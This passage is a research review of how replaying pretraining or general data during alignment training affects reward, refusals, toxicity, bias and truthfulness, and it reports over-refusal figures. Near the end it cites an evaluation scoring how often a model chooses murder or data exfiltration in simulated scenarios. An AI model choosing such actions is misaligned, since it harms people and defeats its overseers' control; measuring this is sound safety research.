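Lin and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for replay in 2023. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public. After fine-tuning it on conversations, they aligned it by rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the team trained the model on the selected answers. For the replay runs, they collected these answers and trained the conversation-tuned model on them together with randomly chosen pretraining text.

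The alignment data was 400 million tokens, and the replayed text ranged from a quarter of that amount to four times as much, giving replay fractions from 20% to 80%. The team added the replayed text on top of the alignment data, so any loss of reward could not come from having fewer alignment examples.

The main rival was model averaging, which needs no pretraining data. It takes the value of each parameter before RLHF (θ₀) and after it (θ), and computes

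θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Setting α = 0 gives the earlier model, and α = 1 gives the aligned one. A developer can try many values of α without more training, but each new replay fraction requires another training run.

Averaging gave the better trade-off on common-sense questions and on translation from French to English. Replay did better only on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since replay had access to the original data. They suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. Their estimates of its share of the pretraining data range from 0.01% to 0.03%, but their token counts (1.6 billion out of 1.2 trillion) imply about 0.13%. The explanation is plausible with any of these figures, since all are tiny.

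The result agrees with OpenAI's more than it first appears to. Lin and colleagues measured reading comprehension with SQuAD and DROP, essentially the tests OpenAI had used to tune γ, and replay did well on them in both studies. That choice of tests may partly explain OpenAI's success, but its largest model also recovered about three quarters of the few-shot performance it had lost on translation, where replay did worse than averaging in the later study.

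Replay did worse than averaging because it lost more reward for the same ability, or kept less ability at the same reward. This does not mean that replay returned the model to its state before RLHF. The comparison measured alignment only by reward and included no human ratings, so it does not show whether people would have noticed a difference.

Lin and colleagues also tested KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger values reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging did much better. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the model reached its best reward.

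Moving a model partway back toward its earlier weights did not always make its answers worse. The team recommends α = 0.2, which by its formula puts the model only a fifth of the way from the old weights to the aligned ones, and reports no loss of alignment there. It then developed a version of averaging that uses different ratios for different layers and applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, an assistant trained with DPO. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its scores for reading, common sense and translation also rose. A second Zephyr model's win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%.

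### A large loss of safety from general conversations

Experiments from 2026 test safety rather than reward, and use conversations rather than web text. The most worrying result for replay comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They further trained two instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 safety examples. In the replay condition, they added 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with ranked answers. They also tested weight averaging.

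The table shows scores on StrongREJECT, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, with higher scores meaning safer responses. The last column gives the share of the safety gain lost when the team added general data.

| Model and training | Before | Safety data only | With averaging | With general data | Gain lost with general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 56.6 | 97.3 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 64% |
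| Llama, DPO | 56.6 | 97.7 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 98% |
| Qwen, supervised | 44.8 | 90.5 | 66.7 | 70.4 | 44% |
| Qwen, DPO | 44.8 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 46.9 | 89% |

With DPO, general data almost cancelled the new safety training. Developers had already aligned the "Before" models, so the models returned close to that starting point, not to the behaviour of a base model. Averaging also removed between about half and three quarters of the safety gain, so its good results on reward in the study by Lin and colleagues do not carry over to refusals.

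DPO on safety data alone cut Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 67.3 to 41.2, and general data brought it back to 64.5. Qwen lost only about one point on IFEval. General data did not recover that point, but it did restore Qwen's accuracy on short factual questions. A developer training Qwen with general data would have given up most of the safety gain for a rather small benefit.

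This does not contradict OpenAI's flat human ratings, because the two experiments differed in nearly every way. UltraFeedback consists of requests and answers, so it shares far more contexts with safety data than web pages do. Many of its preferred answers were probably chosen for being more helpful, which could teach the model to comply. The share of general data was also larger than the equal number of examples suggests. In the supervised runs for which Sun and colleagues report token counts, adding general data raised the total from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, so about 84% of the tokens were general. The team tested only one amount of general data, so the experiment cannot show whether a smaller amount would have preserved both safety and instruction following.

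### Recent sweeps of the mixing ratio

Menezes and colleagues trained their Portuguese model on safety examples mixed with general data, and raised the general share from 10% to 60%. The trend in over-refusal reversed when the general share reached 40–50%. A developer therefore cannot assume that more general data always makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal rates also do not show whether the extra general data weakened refusals of harmful requests.

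*A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar experiment with examples about moral values. A mixture with only about 10% value data gave the best balance of value-related and general performance. The mixture's composition mattered less than whether the model had any instruction training at all. This suggests that alignment data need not dominate a mixture to have an effect, though the study measured values and general tasks rather than resistance to harmful requests.

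*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) also combined reinforcement learning with a next-token loss. Removing that loss cut the average score from 46.9 to 33.8 for one model and from 59.1 to 42.4 for another, so the two objectives can support each other. However, the experiment only compared training with and without the loss, and it measured reasoning rather than human preference.

Even safety data can have an optimal replay ratio. *GR-SAP* (2026) replayed safety examples, rather than pretraining data, while fine-tuning aligned models on tasks such as school mathematics, and varied the mixing ratio from 0 to 0.3. At 0.1, the rate of harmful answers from OLMo2 on a jailbreak test fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after mathematics training. As the ratio approached 0.3, harmful answers became more common again in most cases, and Llama 3's rate on the same test rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. The paper suggests that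 too much auxiliary data adds noise and shifts the model's distribution, but does not isolate the cause. If the effect holds up, a developer who tests only a very low and a very high ratio could miss the best setting between them.

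## Toxicity, bias and truthfulness with and without replay

OpenAI's human ratings hardly changed with the replay weight, but they mostly measured helpfulness. In the same 2022 study, Ouyang and colleagues ran automatic tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness on models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size they tested GPT-3, a model trained with ordinary RLHF (which they call "PPO", after the reinforcement learning algorithm), and a model trained with PPO-ptx. Comparing the three can distinguish dilution from reversal. As in the preference tests, the "PPO" models had already seen some replay in their supervised stage.

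### Toxicity

OpenAI had each model continue 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, such as "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so". An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The sample had an unusually high share of toxic openings, which inflated all the scores, so the differences between models matter more than the scores themselves. OpenAI ran the test three times: with no instruction, with a request to be polite and respectful, and with a request to be as biased and offensive as possible.

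| Instruction | Size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3B | 0.228 | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| None | 6B | 0.229 | 0.214 | 0.227 |
| None | 175B | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Respectful | 1.3B | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Respectful | 6B | 0.232 | 0.176 | 0.204 |
| Respectful | 175B | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Offensive | 1.3B | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| Offensive | 6B | 0.261 | 0.382 | 0.512 |
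| Offensive | 175B | 0.285 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, replay reversed all or nearly all of PPO's improvement at every size. PPO-ptx scored the same as GPT-3 at 1.3B, slightly lower at 6B and slightly higher at 175B. The improvement was small, however, as PPO had lowered GPT-3's toxicity by less than 7% at the two smaller sizes and by about 1% at the largest.

Differences this small could partly be chance. If the scores of individual continuations had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 0.004. The increases of 0.015 and 0.013 at the smaller sizes would then be too large to dismiss as sampling error, but the three 175B models would be too close to tell apart. This calculation leaves out variation from training the same model again.

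*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found similarly small gains. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, then fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The paper attributes the rise to toxic text in some of the answers that people had preferred. Where ordinary preference training barely reduces toxicity, replay has little improvement to reverse.

The results differed when the prompt asked for respectful text. PPO-ptx was less toxic than PPO at 1.3B and 175B but more toxic at 6B, and both methods had an average toxicity score of 0.193 across the three sizes. PPO-ptx's improvement over GPT-3 was half of PPO's at 6B and larger than PPO's at the other sizes. Replay therefore had no consistent effect on toxicity under this instruction.

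The overlap argument could explain why the two prompts gave different results. A bare sentence opening could easily occur on a web page, so the pretraining loss directly trains the model to continue it with typical web text. A request to complete the sentence respectfully looks more like the prompts used in RLHF, so web text has less influence on how the model responds to it.

The toxicity that returns on bare openings should also depend on which text the developer replays. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the paper that introduced the test, found that all five language models it examined could produce text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 samples, even with no prompt. A model set to write in the style of Wikipedia was significantly less toxic than the others, which suggests that models acquire toxicity from their pretraining data.

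At both 6B and 175B, both kinds of aligned model were much more toxic than GPT-3 when given the offensive instruction. They were better at following instructions, and OpenAI had not trained them to refuse this one. Replay raised toxicity further at 6B but lowered it slightly at 175B. The rise at 6B can't be a return to GPT-3's behaviour, because GPT-3 was far less toxic on the same prompts.

Labelers also rated how three 175B models (GPT-3, the supervised model and PPO-ptx) continued 1,729 prompts. They found PPO-ptx less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about equally toxic without it, which agrees with the automatic scores. They didn't rate PPO, so the human ratings don't compare it with PPO-ptx.

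### Bias

OpenAI measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. In Winogender, the detail is a pronoun, as when a mechanic reports that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. In CrowS-Pairs, it may be a name, such as Carl or Jerome. The score is the entropy of the model's choice between the two sentences. A model that gives each sentence a probability of 50% scores 1 bit, the maximum, which counts as unbiased. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits.

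On CrowS-Pairs with no instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.448, 0.430 and 0.410, from the smallest model to the largest. PPO scored lower, at 0.355, 0.361 and 0.326, so RLHF made the models more biased by this metric. PPO-ptx scored almost the same as GPT-3, at 0.448, 0.434 and 0.413. On Winogender it also came within 0.01 of GPT-3 at every size. Returning to the base model's behaviour is not always harmful, because here it reversed a side effect of alignment training.

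The metric is a weak measure of prejudice, however, because it ignores which sentence the model prefers, so a model that confidently chooses the stereotyped sentence scores the same as one that confidently rejects it. Ouyang and colleagues note that their instruction-trained models seemed more certain whether or not their choices were stereotyped. The safest interpretation is that replay restored GPT-3's uncertainty.

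With the respectful instruction, PPO-ptx scored 0.310, 0.273 and 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, much closer to PPO (0.281, 0.258 and 0.270) than to GPT-3 (0.419, 0.413 and 0.362). As with toxicity, the PPO-ptx models resembled GPT-3 on bare text, but much less when the prompt contained an instruction. The pattern was less clear on Winogender, where the 175B PPO-ptx model recovered more than half of the entropy that PPO had lost. Winogender has only 120 questions, so its scores are noisier.

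### Truthfulness

Replay hurt performance more on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions about common misconceptions include whether coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI used three prompts. The first showed the model six example questions and answers. The second told it to research each answer carefully and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The third combined the two. Specially trained models then judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative.

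The table gives the percentage of true answers. The last column gives the share of PPO's improvement over GPT-3 that remained with replay. At 175B with examples, for instance, PPO improved on GPT-3 by 47.1 points and PPO-ptx by 42.8 points, so 91% of the gain remained.

| Prompt | Size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.3B | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 | None |
| Examples | 6B | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 70% |
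| Examples | 175B | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 91% |
| Instruction | 1.3B | 34.0 | 63.4 | 35.5 | 5% |
| Instruction | 6B | 41.4 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 62% |
| Instruction | 175B | 57.0 | 87.9 | 81.5 | 79% |
| Both | 1.3B | 33.5 | 80.7 | 32.2 | None |
| Both | 6B | 34.8 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 35% |
| Both | 175B | 43.8 | 94.4 | 61.0 | 34% |

The smallest model lost essentially all of its gain under every prompt. Human raters also judged the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful and informative than GPT-3 of the same size, while the other RLHF models improved on GPT-3. This is the clearest case of reversal in OpenAI's results, because it appears in both the human and automatic evaluations.

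Larger models kept more of the gain when the prompt contained only the examples or only the instruction. This fits the idea that small models have less capacity to hold both old and new behaviour. But OpenAI used the same replay weight at every size, and the best weight for truthfulness may differ between sizes.

At 175B, replay reduced truthfulness much more when the prompt combined the instruction with the examples. PPO-ptx gave untrue answers 39% of the time, against about 6% for PPO. Overlap with web text does not easily explain this, because the examples alone look at least as much like a web page, and with them replay reduced truthfulness by only about four points. Replay may have preserved GPT-3's tendency to imitate examples, since adding the examples to the instruction made both GPT-3 and PPO-ptx less truthful at 175B but made PPO more truthful. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

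Because "I have no comment" counts as true, the next table divides the answers given under the instruction alone into three groups.

| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6B | 21.2% | 20.2% | 58.6% |
| PPO, 6B | 18.7% | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| PPO-ptx, 6B | 35.0% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3, 175B | 22.6% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| PPO, 175B | 38.2% | 49.7% | 12.1% |
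| PPO-ptx, 175B | 49.4% | 32.1% | 18.5% |

At 175B, replay raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 38.2% to 49.4%, but it also raised the share that were not true by 6.4 points. A developer who considers a false answer as bad as a true and informative one is good would prefer PPO-ptx, while one who considers it twice as bad would narrowly prefer PPO. At 6B, replay increased false answers by more than true and informative ones, so PPO would be preferable under either weighting.

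The benefit did not extend to the other prompts. At 175B, replay lowered the share of true and informative answers from 75.2% to 68.9% with the examples alone, and from 58.8% to 31.5% with both the examples and the instruction.

The automatic judges are another source of doubt. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metric overstated the PPO models' gains. Correcting for this could considerably change the share of PPO's gain that PPO-ptx keeps. If the metric had added 20 points to both PPO and PPO-ptx at 6B with the examples, the corrected share would be 34% instead of 70%. If it had favoured PPO more than PPO-ptx, replay would have done less damage than the table suggests.

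With 817 questions, sampling error might account for the loss of about four points at 175B with examples, but the losses of 11 points at 6B and 25 points at 1.3B are too large for that. The losses could still vary between training runs, which the table can't show because it gives only one score for each model, size and prompt.

On customers' tasks that required using only a supplied text, OpenAI's replay-trained models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A large improvement evidently remained despite replay on these prompts, which were similar to those used in RLHF. These figures don't show whether PPO without replay would have reduced the rate further.

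### OpenAI's warning and the missing refusal test

The toxicity results on bare openings are consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' warning that replay may make undesirable behaviours in the pretraining data more likely. The results do not test this directly, because OpenAI did not compare replayed text with different levels of toxicity. The team suggested filtering the replayed text or adding synthetic instructions to it.

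The results also cannot show whether replay weakens refusals, because OpenAI left training models to refuse for later work.

### Later evidence

A limited search of preprints found no later experiment that added pretraining text to alignment training and measured refusals or toxicity with and without it. Sun and colleagues measured harmful answers with and without general data, but that data consisted of conversations. Several other relevant studies each leave out part of the comparison.

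*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes an RLHF recipe that includes a KL penalty and OpenAI's pretraining loss. Training used 8,000 prompts about harmlessness and 20,000 about helpfulness. On new harmlessness prompts in English, human annotators preferred the RLHF model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. RLHF that trains for harmlessness can therefore improve it substantially even with a pretraining loss. The comparison does not show whether the gain would have been larger without replay, because the supervised model had no RLHF.

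Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, tested a base model, its aligned version, and the aligned version after further pretraining. The aligned model was Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had aligned with supervised training and RLHF. Li and Lee then trained it on 1 billion tokens of ordinary Traditional Chinese text, in a separate stage after alignment. In the table, lower is better for toxicity and repetition, and higher is better for truthfulness.

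| Test | Base model | Aligned model | After Chinese text | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, English | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Over 99% |
| Toxicity, Chinese | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 | 78% |
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 21% |
| Truthfulness, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 68% |
| Repetition, English | 0.843 | 0.080 | 0.137 | 93% |
| Repetition, Chinese | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.552 | 35% |

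The later training left English toxicity almost unchanged but brought back some toxicity in Chinese. It also brought back much of the base model's repetition in Chinese, which makes responses less helpful but which a toxicity test would not detect. English truthfulness lost most of its gain over the base model, although that gain was only 5.6 points.

The rise in Chinese toxicity may come partly from the model switching from English to Chinese. The aligned model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, but after the new training it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. Li and Lee also trained versions with LoRA, a method that updates a small set of added parameters. A version that wrote Chinese 29% of the time scored 0.79 for toxicity, while one trained with a higher learning rate wrote Chinese 91% of the time and scored 7.97. Alignment training may have affected the model's Chinese less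 than its English. The toxicity classifier may also be less reliable in Chinese, since its makers developed the benchmark in English.

This is a harsher test than PPO-ptx, because the model learned a large amount of unfamiliar text without any alignment examples. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of poisoned training data, found a milder effect in a control run on clean text. In that run, further pretraining changed a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, by no more than about 0.005. The control measures only the change from the starting model, so it does not show how much aligned behaviour the model had at the start. The model's refusals could also have changed while its preference score stayed nearly constant.

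*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measures refusals, but adds the web text before alignment training. Two copies of Pythia-1B, a small open model, received another 500 million tokens of pretraining, one on web text and the other on safety text. Both then had the same supervised training and DPO. The copy with safety text lost less of its refusal behaviour during DPO on all three refusal tests. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, the models with web text and safety text began with refusal rates of 89.5% and 88.2%, so web text just before alignment did not stop the model from learning to refuse. The refusal rate of the model with web text then fell far more. Without a version that received neither kind of text, the experiment cannot show whether web text made refusals more fragile or safety text made them more durable.

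In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured attack success and over-refusal with and without replay, but they replayed safety examples rather than pretraining text. They fine-tuned aligned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models on code, German summaries and science questions, adding 500 safety examples to every 5,000 task examples. Compared with the aligned Mistral model before this fine-tuning, ordinary supervised replay lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Training the model to match its original predictions on the same examples lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by only 5.1 points.

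Their experiment also included control runs in which the replayed safety examples still took up space in the training batches but contributed nothing to the loss. The number of updates and the mixing of the data therefore stayed the same, and only the replay loss differed. The same control with web text in place of safety examples could isolate the effect of pretraining replay on refusals.

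## Controlled experiments in which replay helps the new task

In a series of small controlled experiments, Kotha and Liang found that mixing the right amount of web text into a training stage improved the model's performance on that stage's own data. This is the best evidence that replay does not inevitably dilute new training, although they did not measure refusals, toxicity or human preference.

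### What Kotha and Liang varied

They trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch on about 4 billion tokens. Nearly all came from C4, a filtered collection of web text. Only 4 million came from a target dataset, which was FineMath (mathematics), StarCoder (code) or Flan (tasks phrased as instructions, with answers). This share, about 0.1%, is roughly the size of a specialised dataset relative to a modern pretraining corpus.

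The first stage of training used only web text. The second repeated the target data many times and added a replay fraction ρ of web text. Replay lengthens the second stage, so Kotha and Liang shortened the first to keep the total at 1,024 steps. One pass through the target data took about one step. The model could repeat the data up to 64 times before it overfitted, memorising the examples and getting worse on new ones.

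With 64 passes and no replay, the model trains on web text for 960 steps and then on target data for 64. At ρ = 0.75, it trains on web text for 768 steps and then on a mixture for 256 steps, 192 of which are web text. Both models get 960 steps of web text and 64 steps of target data in total, so any gain from replay must come from the order of the data and the longer second stage, not from extra data or training.

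### Data efficiency

Kotha and Liang measured the loss on target examples that they had kept out of training, and converted it into a more intuitive quantity, data efficiency. They first trained reference models that had target data spread evenly through training, using between 4 million and 64 million target tokens. They then fitted a curve to the results,

L(D) = aDᵇ + c

where D is the number of target tokens, L is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The curve converts any model's loss into the number of target tokens that the reference method would need to reach it. Dividing this number for one method by the number for another gives the gain in data efficiency.

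Suppose ordinary fine-tuning matches the reference method trained on 5 million tokens, and fine-tuning with replay matches it trained on 10 million. The gain is 2×, meaning that ordinary fine-tuning would need about twice as much target data to match replay. The loss can change by much less than a factor of two. If b were −0.1 and c were zero, a 2× gain would lower the loss by only about 7%.

### Gains in fine-tuning and midtraining

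The table gives the gain at the best replay fraction for each dataset. The last column shows the gain when Kotha and Liang could also move some of the target data into the first stage.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Midtraining with replay and earlier target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

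The paper's abstract reports maximum gains of 1.87× and 2.06× without naming a dataset. The caption of the opening figure attributes both to FineMath, but the detailed results attribute both to Flan. The caption is probably wrong, because another passage supports the detailed results for midtraining. It reports that replay alone achieved 67.4% of the possible gain for FineMath and 46.0% for Flan on a logarithmic scale, and the table's values give almost the same shares (ln 1.85 / ln 2.49 = 67.4% and ln 2.06 / ln 4.80 = 46.1%).

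The fine-tuning and midtraining columns have different baselines. In the fine-tuning experiments, each stage had its own learning-rate schedule, as when a developer fine-tunes a finished model. In the midtraining experiments, one schedule covered both stages, holding the learning rate steady and then lowering it sharply over the last tenth of training. Without replay, the midtraining baseline was 2.77 times as data-efficient as the fine-tuning baseline on Flan, 6.37 times on FineMath and 9.92 times on StarCoder. The training schedule mattered more than replay, though a developer who starts from a finished model usually cannot change the schedule.

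Code tolerated less replay than mathematics or instructions did, even though C4's filters remove code. So Flan's greater similarity to web text did not make replay more harmful, presumably because Flan and web text rarely conflicted.

### When replay stops helping

Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the target data in the first stage. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the StarCoder data into that stage, changing the replay fraction no longer helped and sometimes increased the loss. Replay also helped much less for FineMath and Flan when the first stage included some target data.

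In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in models with 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of music notation with 0%, 10% or 20% replay, tuning the learning rate separately for each level. Replay at 10% helped a model that had seen no music data in pretraining, and higher replay slowed overfitting. But a model that had seen the music data throughout pretraining did better without replay than the other model did with replay.

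Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, compared training on a mixture of specialised and web data with training on specialised data alone. After later fine-tuning on code or mathematics, models trained on the mixture had lower loss on both the new task and web text. However, the code mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens of training and the code-only stage after 83 billion. The benefit may therefore come partly from seeing code earlier, which makes this comparison weaker evidence for replay than the experiments with a fixed number of steps.

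Extra replay can also hurt performance on the new task. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, mixing in up to 5% pretraining text. In an example using 900,000 tokens of company emails, loss on new emails first fell and then rose as the replay fraction increased. The effect was small, and clearest in small models. Across the study, 1% replay prevented most forgetting of web text, with almost no harm to the new task.

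A strong KL penalty can hinder learning of the new task much more when model capacity is limited. In the Spanish experiments by Marek and colleagues, every model reached the target loss under a weak KL penalty, though with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily pretrained models failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data.

### Tests on models with 8 billion parameters

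Kotha and Liang also tested replay on two Llama models that Meta had already trained. They no longer kept the total number of steps fixed, so replay added training rather than moving web text from an earlier stage.

In the first test, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an aligned assistant, on human demonstrations of web navigation and scored its predicted actions against recorded ones. Accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and replaying data from OpenHermes and UltraChat, two sets of instructions and conversations, raised it by up to 4.5%. Replaying this data helped more than replaying demonstrations from another web navigation dataset, so the benefit did not come only from extra practice at similar tasks. Without replay, tuning weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero, improved accuracy by less than 2%.

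In the second test, they trained the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying SlimPajama, a public substitute for Llama's pretraining data, raised accuracy on a Basque common-sense reasoning test by up to 2%, and many replay fractions gave some improvement.

Neither test involved replaying pretraining text to an aligned model. In the web navigation test, replaying general conversations helped an assistant learn a new skill, and in the Basque test, replaying web text helped a base model learn a language. Replaying web text to an aligned model could affect its learning differently. Kotha and Liang also did not check whether the web navigation model still refused harmful requests.

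### Why replay might help

Kotha and Liang hypothesize two reasons why ordinary fine-tuning does worse. One is instability, in which the loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning and then takes some time to recover. Replay may reduce the jump by making the change of data less abrupt, and it also lengthens the fine-tuning stage, which gives the model more time to recover. This fits OpenAI's finding that RLHF was less sensitive to the learning rate with replay.

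The paper's other explanation is overfitting, which it illustrates with a linear regression that has 400 parameters. The model first fits a large pretraining dataset, then learns a correction from a small fine-tuning dataset whose true parameters are slightly different. With fewer than 400 new examples, the correction can fit every example exactly, including the random noise, and the model can predict worse than random guessing. Replayed examples need almost no correction, so adding them keeps the correction small.

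Keeping the correction small is also how replay could dilute alignment, so the same mechanism can help or hurt. An invented case with a single parameter makes this easier to see. Training should move the parameter from 0 to 1. Each new example gives a reading of 1 plus noise with a variance of 4, each replayed example gives a reading of 0 plus the same amount of noise, and the model averages all the readings. With n new examples and m replayed ones, the expected squared error is

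(m/(n + m))² + 4/(n + m)

The first term is the error from dilution, which grows with the replay fraction. The second is the error from noise, which shrinks as the total number of examples grows.

| New examples | No replay | 50% replay | 75% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

With four new examples, 50% replay reduces the error by a quarter. With 16, the same replay fraction increases it by half, because the new examples already average out most of the noise. If alignment works similarly, replay should help most when a developer has few or inconsistent demonstrations and repeats them many times. It should help less, or do harm, when the alignment dataset is large and consistent. This setup exaggerates the danger of replaying web text, however, because it assumes every replayed example contradicts the new ones.

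In the 400-parameter regression, directly penalising large corrections worked much better than replay. Kotha and Liang expected weight decay to play a similar role in language models, but it had little effect on the loss. Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero rather than toward their pretrained values, so it may be a poor substitute for a penalty on the correction. A developer might therefore get the same benefit as replay, perhaps with less dilution, by limiting overfitting in a better way.

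### Replay in instruction training

Two older experiments are closer to alignment because they mixed pretraining text into the stage that teaches a base model to follow instructions. In one, Ouyang and colleagues compared 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining text in the supervised stage before RLHF. Only the 10% setting stood out, though the proportion seemed to matter little.

The result suggests that the best replay fraction lies between 0% and 50%, but the comparison tested only two nonzero fractions. The labelers rated the models only after reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come from a better starting point for that stage rather than from better supervised training.

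*OPT-IML* (2022) reports a similar sweep with a 30-billion-parameter model. Pretraining text made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the updates during instruction training. Scores on types of task that were missing from the instruction data, or only partly covered by it, improved as replay rose to 10%, then declined. The team chose 5%, based on average scores. Replay thus helped the model generalise to new instructions, but the tests did not measure human preference or safety.

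The best replay fraction is lower in these experiments than in the small models. Kotha and Liang list replay fractions starting at 25%, whereas scores in *OPT-IML* began to fall somewhere between 10% and 50%. Kotha and Liang's small models repeated 4 million target tokens dozens of times, so replay probably had more overfitting to prevent. A fraction that works well in one setting may therefore be too high in another.

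### Why lower loss does not show better alignment

Kotha and Liang measured only loss in the 150-million-parameter experiments, because models that small did no better than chance on the practical tests. Loss on instruction data measures how well a model predicts a given set of answers, so it does not directly measure whether people prefer the model's own answers or whether the model refuses harmful requests.

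At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised models by reward score because it predicted human preference better than validation loss did. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that the supervised loss does not correspond to a win rate, even when the training data consists of answers that people preferred.

A model's average loss can improve while its refusals become much less reliable. As an invented example, suppose a refusal is 100 tokens long and the first token determines whether the model refuses. If the probability of that token falls from 99% to 90%, the model fails to refuse ten times as often, but the loss on the token rises by only about 0.1. If the loss on each of the other 99 tokens falls by 0.01, their total loss falls by about 1, so the average loss still improves. A gain on Flan therefore cannot rule out harm to safety.

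Whether replay helps also depends on the type of target data. Flan teaches a model to complete ordinary tasks, and web text contains many of the facts and language skills those tasks need. Refusing a request may depend less on such knowledge and more on overriding the helpful answer. Sun and colleagues found that general conversations removed much of a new safety gain, which shows that general performance can improve while refusals weaken.

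Replay may also help less in current training pipelines than in the small experiments. Many developers now include instruction data in midtraining, so the model has seen similar examples before supervised alignment training begins. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, this early exposure removed most of the benefit of replay. Refusal examples may still be scarce in midtraining, and if so, replay could help the model learn to refuse, but the experiments did not include refusal data.

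## Experiments on order: general data before, during or after alignment

Most of Kotha and Liang's experiments used the web text in the same training stage as the new task. A developer could instead train on general data after alignment training, and this choice can determine whether the model keeps its aligned behaviour.

### The same kind of replay, mixed in or added afterwards

De la Fuente and Conmy provide the clearest comparison of the two schedules, using Qwen3-32B, a model that already follows instructions. They started from Model-Spec Midtraining, a recent alignment project. One part of it fine-tunes Qwen on answers that Claude Opus wrote from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence, to make the model less self-interested. It did, but it also made Qwen much worse at GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

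The experiments measured the trained behaviour with an agentic misalignment (AM) score, which averages the rates at which the model chooses murder and exfiltration (moving data out of a system without permission) in simulated scenarios. Each rate comes from 300 runs. A lower AM means that the alignment training had more effect.

The alignment data consisted of 9,963 of Opus's answers. The replay data consisted of Qwen's own answers to 2,956 everyday instructions unrelated to the philosophy. These made up 23% of the examples when they were mixed in from the start.

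| Training | GPQA accuracy | AM |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Alignment data only | 0.48 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Replay mixed in from the start | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Replay added afterwards | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Both schedules restored GPQA accuracy. Mixed replay kept about 95% of the improvement in AM, while late replay returned AM to the range of the original Qwen. Late replay therefore reversed the alignment training, although the model went back to behaving like an ordinary assistant rather than a base model.

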